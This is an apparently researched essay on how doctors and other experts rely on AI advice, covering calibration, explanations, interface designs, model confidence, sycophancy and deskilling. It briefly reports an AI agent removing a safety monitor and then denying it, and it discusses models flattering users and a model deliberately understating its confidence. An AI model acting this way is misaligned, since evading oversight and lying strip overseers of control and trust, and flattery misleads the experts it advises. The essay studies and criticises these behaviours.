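When participants weren't shown the correct answers, an assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. All participants had read that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically. Since everyone got this warning, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect, but it clearly didn't replace feedback.

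In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. They could often tell that a particular argument was bad, but this didn't make them more suspicious of the assistant the next time.

Feedback also has a drawback, because students who had learned that the assistant was always right were the easiest to mislead when it finally made a mistake. In Lee and See's terms, feedback improved their calibration but not their resolution, since knowing how often to believe the assistant didn't help them recognise an error. Feedback was also less effective when people were unsure of their answers. In an earlier experiment with 123 students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61 percent of the time on a question they felt unsure about.

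The participants were students and, in one experiment, adults recruited online. The assistants ran on older models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Experts might do better, but the evidence isn't encouraging. Participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly were no harder to persuade, though those who liked thinking hard were.

Jones and colleagues told people the right answer, but experts seldom get feedback this clear. Bail courts get none about the people they jail, and the doctors in Vinas's experiments had to work out the AI's mistake from dozens of outcomes. When a hospital eventually learns the right answer, it could pass it on, for example by sending radiologists the biopsy results for cases where they and the software disagreed.

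### Quiz players who could silence the AI

Competitive quiz players are experts who get quick feedback. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 of them at two tournaments where each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' suggested answers, explanations and confidence ratings, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 43 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a randomly chosen AI and 82 percent for the final answers.

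The expert players rarely misjudged whether to accept an AI's answer, but they missed good advice more often than they followed bad advice. When they were wrong and an AI was right, they failed to take its answer in about 39 of 998 cases (3.9 percent). When they were right and at least one AI was wrong, they were misled in about 11 of 666 cases (1.7 percent).

About half of the missed advice came from 31 cases in which one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right one. The players kept their wrong answer in 20 of them. A general warning about AI might have made this worse, because a player who distrusted both AIs would also have kept the wrong answer. About 8 out of 11 cases where players were misled came when neither AI supported their right answer. In both situations, the players seem to have decided whether to keep their answer by how many AIs agreed with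 it.

Players got better at choosing between the two AIs. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, players who didn't know the answer picked the right one 27 percent of the time at first and 75 percent by the end. The improvement may be due to feedback, but there was no comparison group without it, and the questions changed from round to round.

The tournaments also had questions that an AI could answer on its own, before its human teammates. A wrong answer could lose the team points, so players could mute an AI for the rest of the game. Given the beginning of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

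A muted AI still gave suggestions on questions the team discussed together. Players could therefore distrust its judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge, much as Lewicki and colleagues' account would recommend. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving the AIs on would have. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much. But 73 percent of muting decisions came later than they should have, which gave the AI more chances to lose points.

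### When general scepticism is justified

If a warning makes people reject right and wrong advice equally often, *a* equals *b*. Under the formula, the warning then helps if the expert is right in more than half of the disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, that is the same as the expert being more accurate than the system, because the two score the same on cases where they agree.

This may well be true of a tool that nobody has tested on the patients or defendants it will be used for. Its developers may report high accuracy, but on a different population. Until someone has checked, an experienced expert has little reason to assume the tool is better than they are.

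A good system can also get worse when conditions change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Suppose the system in the earlier example falls from 85 to 60 percent accuracy, while the expert stays at 75. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 45 cases out of 100, and the expert will be right in 30 of those. Each blind override now adds a third of a correct decision on average, whereas before the change it lost about a third.

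Users may be slow to notice such a change. Peters and Scharlau's participants didn't change their ratings when accuracy fell to 75 percent, and the quiz teams usually muted their AIs too late. It would probably be better for the hospital to monitor the system's accuracy, warn staff when it falls, and tell them when the problem is fixed. The last step matters because distrust didn't fade by itself in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, although reliance seems to have recovered anyway. (Whether a system may honestly understate its own confidence to produce the same caution is a separate question.)

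When someone else's interests shape the advice, the expert often knows which way it is likely to be wrong. A doctor reviewing claims with an insurer's software has more reason to question a recommendation to refuse treatment than one to approve it. Officers using the immigration agency's risk tool after 2017 had reason to doubt its recommendations to detain people, because the agency had removed the option to recommend release. Experts who distrust only the recommendations that serve the other party will reject good advice less often than experts given a general warning.

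But users have to know about the conflict, which they may not be able to detect from the advice. Jones and colleagues asked people who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant how likely it was that it had made honest errors, and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 5.7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead.

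## Interfaces that change when and how advice is shown

Experts given only a general warning must still work out which recommendations to doubt. To help them, designers have built some interfaces that give reasons for a recommendation and others that withhold it until the user has thought about the case.

### Heatmaps and written reasons

If clinicians could see why a program flags pneumonia, they might notice bad reasons. According to Malcom and Smith's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI reviewable in this way. The article describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023.

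In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some cases they saw ratings from a reasonably accurate AI model. For others they saw ratings from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model used.

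Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the other figures.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80, so a clinician who understood the heatmaps had good reason to reject the advice. But with heatmaps, clinicians regained only 2.2 of the 11.3 points they lost with the biased models, and even that could be chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for.

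Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that explanations also disappoint because checking each one takes effort, so people tend to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, explanations could even make wrong advice more persuasive.

Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in 5, did not change in 6 and got worse in 2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5 percent,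 which was not a significant gain.

Language models can give their reasons in words, which are easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. One group had no help. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help. The other two groups gained 5.0 and 2.5 points, which could be chance.

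Spitzer and colleagues report that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed about 30 percent of its wrong diagnoses, while those who saw hardly any explanation followed 25 to 31 percent. These figures don't really support their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors.

The step-by-step group also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. In the cases where the model did equally well in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. (A statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice did still favour it, so the question is open.)

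The list of five diagnoses looks riskier. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis as their own answer 63 to 80 percent of the time. This result comes from only seven cases, and the model didn't fail on exactly the same cases in every format.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

If people don't study explanations, an interface could make them think before they see the advice. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

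Buçinca and colleagues compared three designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. In the first, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button.

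When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent with the ordinary designs to 27 percent with the forcing designs, but people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions.

Over all the questions, people found the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57 percent of the time) as with the ordinary ones (56 percent). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. The forcing designs seem to have prevented some over-reliance while causing some under-reliance.

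Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. The people who most liked or trusted the design they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that lets its staff choose the interface they like best could therefore end up with the most misleading one.

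### A traffic light for each recommendation

A signal that flags doubtful recommendations would spare users from thinking hard about every case. Qazi's group tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The group had earlier shown how much planted errors harm doctors' diagnoses.

In this randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, but the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, below it, a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

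The rating was based on the average confidence that three language models reported in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only if all three models reported complete confidence.

The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). Under the scoring rules, naming the most accurate diagnosis as the most likely earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis on a doctor's list earned only 1 (Syfrah, 2026, a website that reproduces the registration). Much of the improvement therefore probably came from doctors naming the right disease more often.

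As in the group's earlier trial, the average includes three cases with sound advice, so the gain on the flawed cases may have been closer to 15 points. It may have been larger still if the signals also made doctors doubt some sound advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure, because doctors saw both or neither. Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction had so little effect that the light seems more likely than the accuracy figure to have made the difference.

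### When the checking models share the error

GPT-5.1, which had given the advice, was also one of the three models that checked it, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5.1 to miss them. In a hospital, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and a model that has misread a case once may well misread it again when it checks its answer.

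The other two models may not help much if the same symptoms mislead them too. Suppose each checker misses one error in five. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same error 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). Suppose instead that all three miss the same 15 errors in every 100, and that each independently misses 6 percent of the rest. Each still misses about one error in five, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference, but all three now miss the same error about 15 percent of the time, almost 20 times as often.

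Doctors would then see a reassuring light beside wrong advice, and might check that advice less carefully than they would without the light. The quiz players in Gor's study, for example, usually kept a wrong answer when one of their two AIs agreed with it.

Even so, an imperfect light can be useful. Suppose doctors catch 40 percent of errors without a light, 80 percent of errors with a red light and 20 percent of errors with a green one. If a share *s* of all errors gets a green light and the rest get a red one, doctors catch

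0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.2*s*,

which is more than 0.4 as long as *s* is below two-thirds. On these invented numbers, the checkers could fail together quite often before the light did more harm than good. The patients whose errors got a green light would still be worse off.

We can't determine the real value of *s* from the trial. To estimate it, researchers could use the adviser's own mistakes, as Rosbach and colleagues did with their pathology program, and compare panels of checkers that include the adviser with panels that don't.

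### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, changed the interface according to how much the user trusted the AI at that moment. They recruited doctors on Prolific, 20 for each version of the experiment. Each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients by choosing from four conditions. For each patient, the doctor gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

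When doctors had no special help and disagreed with the AI, their decisions depended heavily on how much they trusted it. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

This link between trust and reliance looks much closer than the one Patton and Wickens found. One reason may be that Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust just before each new case. They also calculated their correlations from the average behaviour at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between people.

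The adaptive design added a short argument for the AI's answer when the user's last trust rating was 4 or lower. When the rating was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tested each half of the design on the doctors and on lay people answering science questions, with 30 lay people in each version. At low trust, the supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19 percent. At high trust, the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. Doctors and lay people did best overall when the design used both kinds of argument.

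The doctors became less accurate when the supporting arguments appeared in every case. In the science task, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was thinking did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These percentages apply only to disagreements when the user's trust was low or high. The gains across all disagreements were smaller. The comparison is also imperfect because a helpful argument can change the user's next trust rating, and therefore which later cases count as low or high trust.

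A counter-argument appears whether the AI is right or wrong, so it works as a general warning for the people most likely to accept too much of the AI's advice. This makes sense if they trust the AI too much. The doctors had little reason to trust the simulated AI highly, because it was right about 71 percent of the time, slightly less often than the doctors alone (74 percent). Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user.

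A hospital would also have trouble measuring trust. Few doctors would want to rate their trust after every patient, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what users and the AI had done so far, they couldn't reliably identify moments when it was low or high. Most doctors also don't learn the right answer after each case. A company that can estimate users' trust could use the estimate to manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

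### Having the system compare two opinions

An interface can also put the doctor's reasoning next to the AI's and point out where they differ. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a written case, the system produced a table of their diagnoses, showing who had proposed each one and what evidence counted for or against it. The doctor could discuss the case with the AI before giving a final answer.

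The trial included 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Their first answers also served as the baseline without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
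| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working beat the baseline. The 3-point difference between them could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect one that size. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients.

This seems to contradict Buçinca's finding that people resist wrong advice better if they have to think first. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, and their AI scored well above the physicians. If the advice is usually better than the doctor's own answer, a design that makes doctors more attached to their own answers will tend to lower their scores. It might still protect them in the rare cases where the AI is badly wrong, but this trial wasn't designed to test that.

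The AI's advice sometimes did harm. Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12. One physician in the AI-first group noticed that the system had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold.

When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of the physician-first cases, but in only 3 percent of the AI-first cases. The system had instructions to ignore the physician's answers when forming its own view, but it didn't always do so. An AI that has already read the doctor's answer is a poor source of a second opinion, because its agreement may be very weak evidence that the answer is right. Developers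 could fix this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores, although the AI alone performed about as well as in this trial. The design may well be the reason, but 32 percent of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in this one. A trial that randomly gave physicians either the ordinary chatbot or the collaborative system would test whether the design made the difference.

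### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers put too much weight on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which it calls the "TRAP" of human-AI collaboration. These measures treat advice as either accepted or rejected, but a clinician may follow part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it and do something else.

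An experiment may also give the AI a role that it won't have in a hospital. Clinicians in a study may consider a recommendation carefully because it appears before they decide, but the same recommendation is useless if the hospital's software shows it after they have entered their order.

Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that the AI's task is often only a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis from the AI counts as misleading in an experiment, but with a real patient it might prompt the doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that improves the outcome. A tool may also have benefits that nobody measured. Clinicians can use an AI's explanation to discuss a decision with a patient or justify it to a colleague, which would be a reason to keep some explanations that did little for accuracy.

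The objection is strongest against experiments that end when the participant picks an answer from a list. It applies less to Everett and colleagues, who also scored the doctors' reasoning and next steps. Some advice also requires a yes-or-no decision. Adam Hart, for example, had to decide whether to start the fluids. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic settings, and to study how AI affects the rest of a clinician's work.

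Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of what makes AI advice to clinicians effective, each with at least 30 participants. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only 2 took place in real clinical environments. Just 5 measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Jackson and colleagues recommend that future research aim for "appropriate trust" rather than simply more trust. Sivaraman and colleagues would also want to know whether the advice was useful to the clinicians.

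## What language models say about their own reliability

CheXpert gave radiologists a probability for each finding, whereas a language model usually gives its advice in sentences. The same diagnosis can sound certain or tentative depending on the wording. "This is pneumonia" and "pneumonia seems more likely than heart failure" could come from the same estimate, but a doctor will probably check the second more carefully. Developers partly choose how sure a model sounds when they train it.

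### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, about 90 of them are right. The table uses invented figures to compare a calibrated model with an overconfident one.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
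| 90% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 48 |

A single wrong answer at 90 percent proves nothing, because a calibrated model makes one such mistake in ten. Researchers therefore sort many answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) · |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|.

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total, *c*ₖ is the stated confidence and *a*ₖ is the share that were right. The result is called the expected calibration error. For the overconfident model the gaps are 15, 10 and 2 points, which average 9.

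A model's confidence should also be higher for answers that are more likely to be right, a property Lee and See call resolution. A model that is right 85 percent of the time and reports 85 percent confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but a doctor can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

### What readers infer

Readers can't see a model's confidence unless the wording conveys it. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the confidence inside language models with the confidence that people had in the models' answers. (A language model works by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability it gives each option.)

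They measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. If the model gives its answer a 60 percent chance of being right and readers give it 80 percent, the gap is 20 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the models' accuracy better. This means the models had useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their default explanations.

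The questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The results also measure what people believed, which is a weak guide to what they would do. Experts may react differently to length. In Spitzer's trial, step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its rules for the behaviour of its Claude models, on January 21, 2026. The document describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the revision because more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't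 address.

The constitution says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The Model Spec similarly defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Both companies also want their models to leave decisions to the user, though they put it differently. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the model should help someone who has said they want to improve. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the danger of a model that puts its own judgment above the user's. It writes that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model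 Spec*). The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, such as the likely regret after sending an angry email, but the user decides.

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are statements of intent. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI also admits that its models fall short. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI measures the shortfall with a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in March in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

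### Agreeing with the expert

Flattery, or sycophancy, is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can lead a model to agree with a diagnosis that an expert user has just proposed.

In the first example, the expert and the system agreed on 70 of the 100 patients and were both right on 65, so when they agreed, the expert's answer was 93 percent likely to be right. Now suppose the system sees the expert's answer first and switches to it in half of the 30 disagreements, chosen at random. The two then agree on 85 patients, and the expert is right on 70 of those. Because the expert can't tell which agreements come from flattery, an answer they agree on is now only 82 percent likely to be right. The expert also gets no warning about 10 of the 20 mistakes that the system could have caught.

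A model shouldn't ignore the expert's opinion either, because that opinion is evidence. In the example, the system is right 85 percent of the time overall but only two-thirds of the time when the expert disagrees. A calibrated system told of the disagreement should lower its confidence from 85 to about 67 percent but keep its answer.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both discourage their models from simply telling users what they want to hear. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell told Axios that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for the person. Newsroom America explains that, under the Model Spec, users can ask GPT to take a particular side, but GPT should not assume they want this merely from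 what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, a lawyer can ask for the best argument for a client, but a doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis has not asked GPT to argue for it.

Models have often been sycophantic. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for this reason. Anthropic studied people who had asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of the conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, according to an extract posted in May 2026 by Willison, a programmer. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. The rates may not carry over to doctors or engineers, whose questions more often have checkable answers. Everett's trial is a closer comparison. The system in that trial was far more likely to list all of a physician's diagnoses if it had read them first. This may not have been sycophancy,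 since naming a disease can also draw a model's attention to it.

### Should a model sound less sure than it is?

Suppose a patient has a swollen, red lower leg, and a model estimates an 80 percent chance of cellulitis, a skin infection, and a 20 percent chance of the main alternative, a clot in a deep vein. If the model instead reported 60 percent for cellulitis, the doctor might examine the leg again and find a clot. An unnecessary second look takes a few minutes, but a missed clot can kill. Given how many doctors accepted planted errors, it seems worth considering whether models should deliberately understate their confidence somewhat.

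A model can provide part of the benefit without understating its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that the default explanations they tested left readers too confident, so a model that sounds less sure than those explanations may just be expressing the right amount of confidence.

A cleverer version of the proposal has the model adjust for readers' bias. If readers add 20 points to the confidence a model reports, a model that is 80 percent sure should report 60 percent so that they end up at 80. This would work if every reader added the same amount, but a doctor who took the number literally would be 20 points too low, and experts who have learned to distrust AI might be lower still.

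Understatement is also less cautious than it looks, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent. A model that lowers the probability of cellulitis from 80 to 60 percent raises the combined probability of everything else from 20 to 40. Some patients would then have scans or blood thinners that the true figures don't justify. If a missed clot is much worse than a needless scan, the model can account for that in its recommendation without changing the probability. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of a clot is enough to justify a scan, so the true figure of 20 percent is already high enough.

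A model that always sounds doubtful may also cost doctors some correct advice, as Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction did for their participants.

Understating confidence can even reduce the number of errors that doctors find, if it hides the differences between cases. Suppose half of 1,000 recommendations are each 95 percent likely to be right, and the other half 65 percent. The first half contains 25 errors and the second 175. If the model's stated confidence matches these probabilities, a doctor with time to check 500 recommendations will check the less reliable half and cover 175 of the 200 errors. If the stated confidence is always 65 percent, the doctor has to choose at random, and 500 checks will cover only about 100 errors. The doctor would have to check 875 recommendations to cover 175.

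A model could avoid this by lowering every figure by the same amount, which keeps the order intact. But users who learn the outcomes will work out the discount. If the model gives 50 answers a 60 percent chance of being right, users should expect 30 right answers, but they will see about 40. Once they read "60" as "80", the understatement no longer makes them more cautious. Worse, they may apply the same correction to another tool whose figures are accurate. The understatement would work for longer on doctors who seldom learn the outcomes, but only because they would have little chance to discover that the figures were wrong.

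The honesty objection is strongest here. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A system that understates its confidence wouldn't be deceiving a doctor who had agreed to this beforehand, under this definition. But that doctor would know about the understatement and could correct for it. The company that sells the tool can't easily authorize the understatement alone either, because the constitution doesn't let businesses that build on Claude have it give users false information that could deceive them. OpenAI's passage on agency supports the same conclusion, because a model that understates its confidence to get more checking has decided how the doctor should spend their time without telling them.

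The case against models understating their reliability seems strong even for someone who cares only about patients. Understatement has some benefit when users are too trusting, can't learn the outcomes and have time to check nearly everything, but few hospitals have staff with that much time.

### Truthful ways to prompt a check

A model can encourage checking by being more specific about what it doesn't know. The three replies below, about the patient with the swollen leg, illustrate this. Their wording and the 80 percent figure are invented.

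| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | The patient has cellulitis. Start antibiotics. |
| Blanket disclaimer | The patient may have cellulitis. AI can make mistakes, so always use your own clinical judgement. |
| Specific uncertainty | Cellulitis is most likely, at about 80 percent. The main alternative is a deep vein clot. The weakest step here is assuming that the patient has no risk factors for one, because the notes don't mention surgery, immobility or earlier clots. The fever favours infection, but the swelling fits both. Ask about those risks and measure both calves before ruling out a scan. |

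The disclaimer is true, but it would be just as true if the model were 99 percent sure, so it gives the doctor no reason to examine this leg more closely than the last one. Askell and Carlsmith list adding unnecessary disclaimers among the habits they don't want in Claude, along with answering medical questions poorly out of excessive caution.

The third reply suggests checks for facts that the model lacks and the doctor can get in a minute or two. Adam Hart refused to give fluids because of such a fact. The checks are useful even if the 80 percent is badly wrong, an advantage over any reply that relies on the number alone. Qazi's traffic lights suggest that doctors respond to warnings about a particular case, though a red light doesn't show them what to look for.

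Having a model name its weakest step works only if the model can identify that step. A model that wrongly reports a fever, as Everett's system did, is unlikely to list the fever as its weakest step, and a doctor who checks only what the model suggests will miss the error. It would help if the model also stated the main facts behind its answer, including the actual temperature, so that the doctor could compare them with the chart.

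Presenting contrary evidence has some experimental support, since counter-arguments reduced over-reliance among the most trusting users in Srinivasan and Thomason's study. It can still mislead if the model leaves out how strong the evidence is. Two vivid reasons to suspect a clot may leave a doctor thinking a clot is as likely as not, and Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis among the ways to deceive. The third reply is also several times as long as the others, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length by itself makes people more confident. A developer would need to test whether doctors measure the calves or are merely impressed by the suggestion.

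The model could instead ask for the doctor's view before giving its own. This is honest and respects the doctor's judgement, but it would be tiresome for routine questions, and Buçinca's forcing designs seem to have made users miss some good advice. The model may also simply agree with the view the doctor gives. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion can first commit to a diagnosis by writing it down where the model can't read it.

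## Whether experts keep the skill to catch errors

A prompt to check a recommendation helps only if the expert still knows the job well enough to see what is wrong. For example, a suggestion to measure both calves doesn't help a doctor who can't tell what a difference in size would mean. Experts who use a system every day get less practice working without it, and people who learn the job with the system may never get much. The most direct evidence on losing skills comes from colonoscopy, while research on failing to acquire them has mostly studied programmers.

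### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors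 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that over-reliance was part of the cause.

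The detection rate was 25.3 percent on days with AI. A trial that compared only those days with the AI-free days around them would show a gain of about 3 points from the software, even though both rates were below the 28.4 percent recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may have come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to.

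But the 25.3 percent detection rate with the software on also makes it less certain that the doctors had merely come to depend on it. If they had, they should have done well on the days they used it. Something may have lowered detection both with and without the software.

A heavier workload is one possible explanation. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had started to hurry.

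The patients also differed. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients, and people from a waiting list may differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

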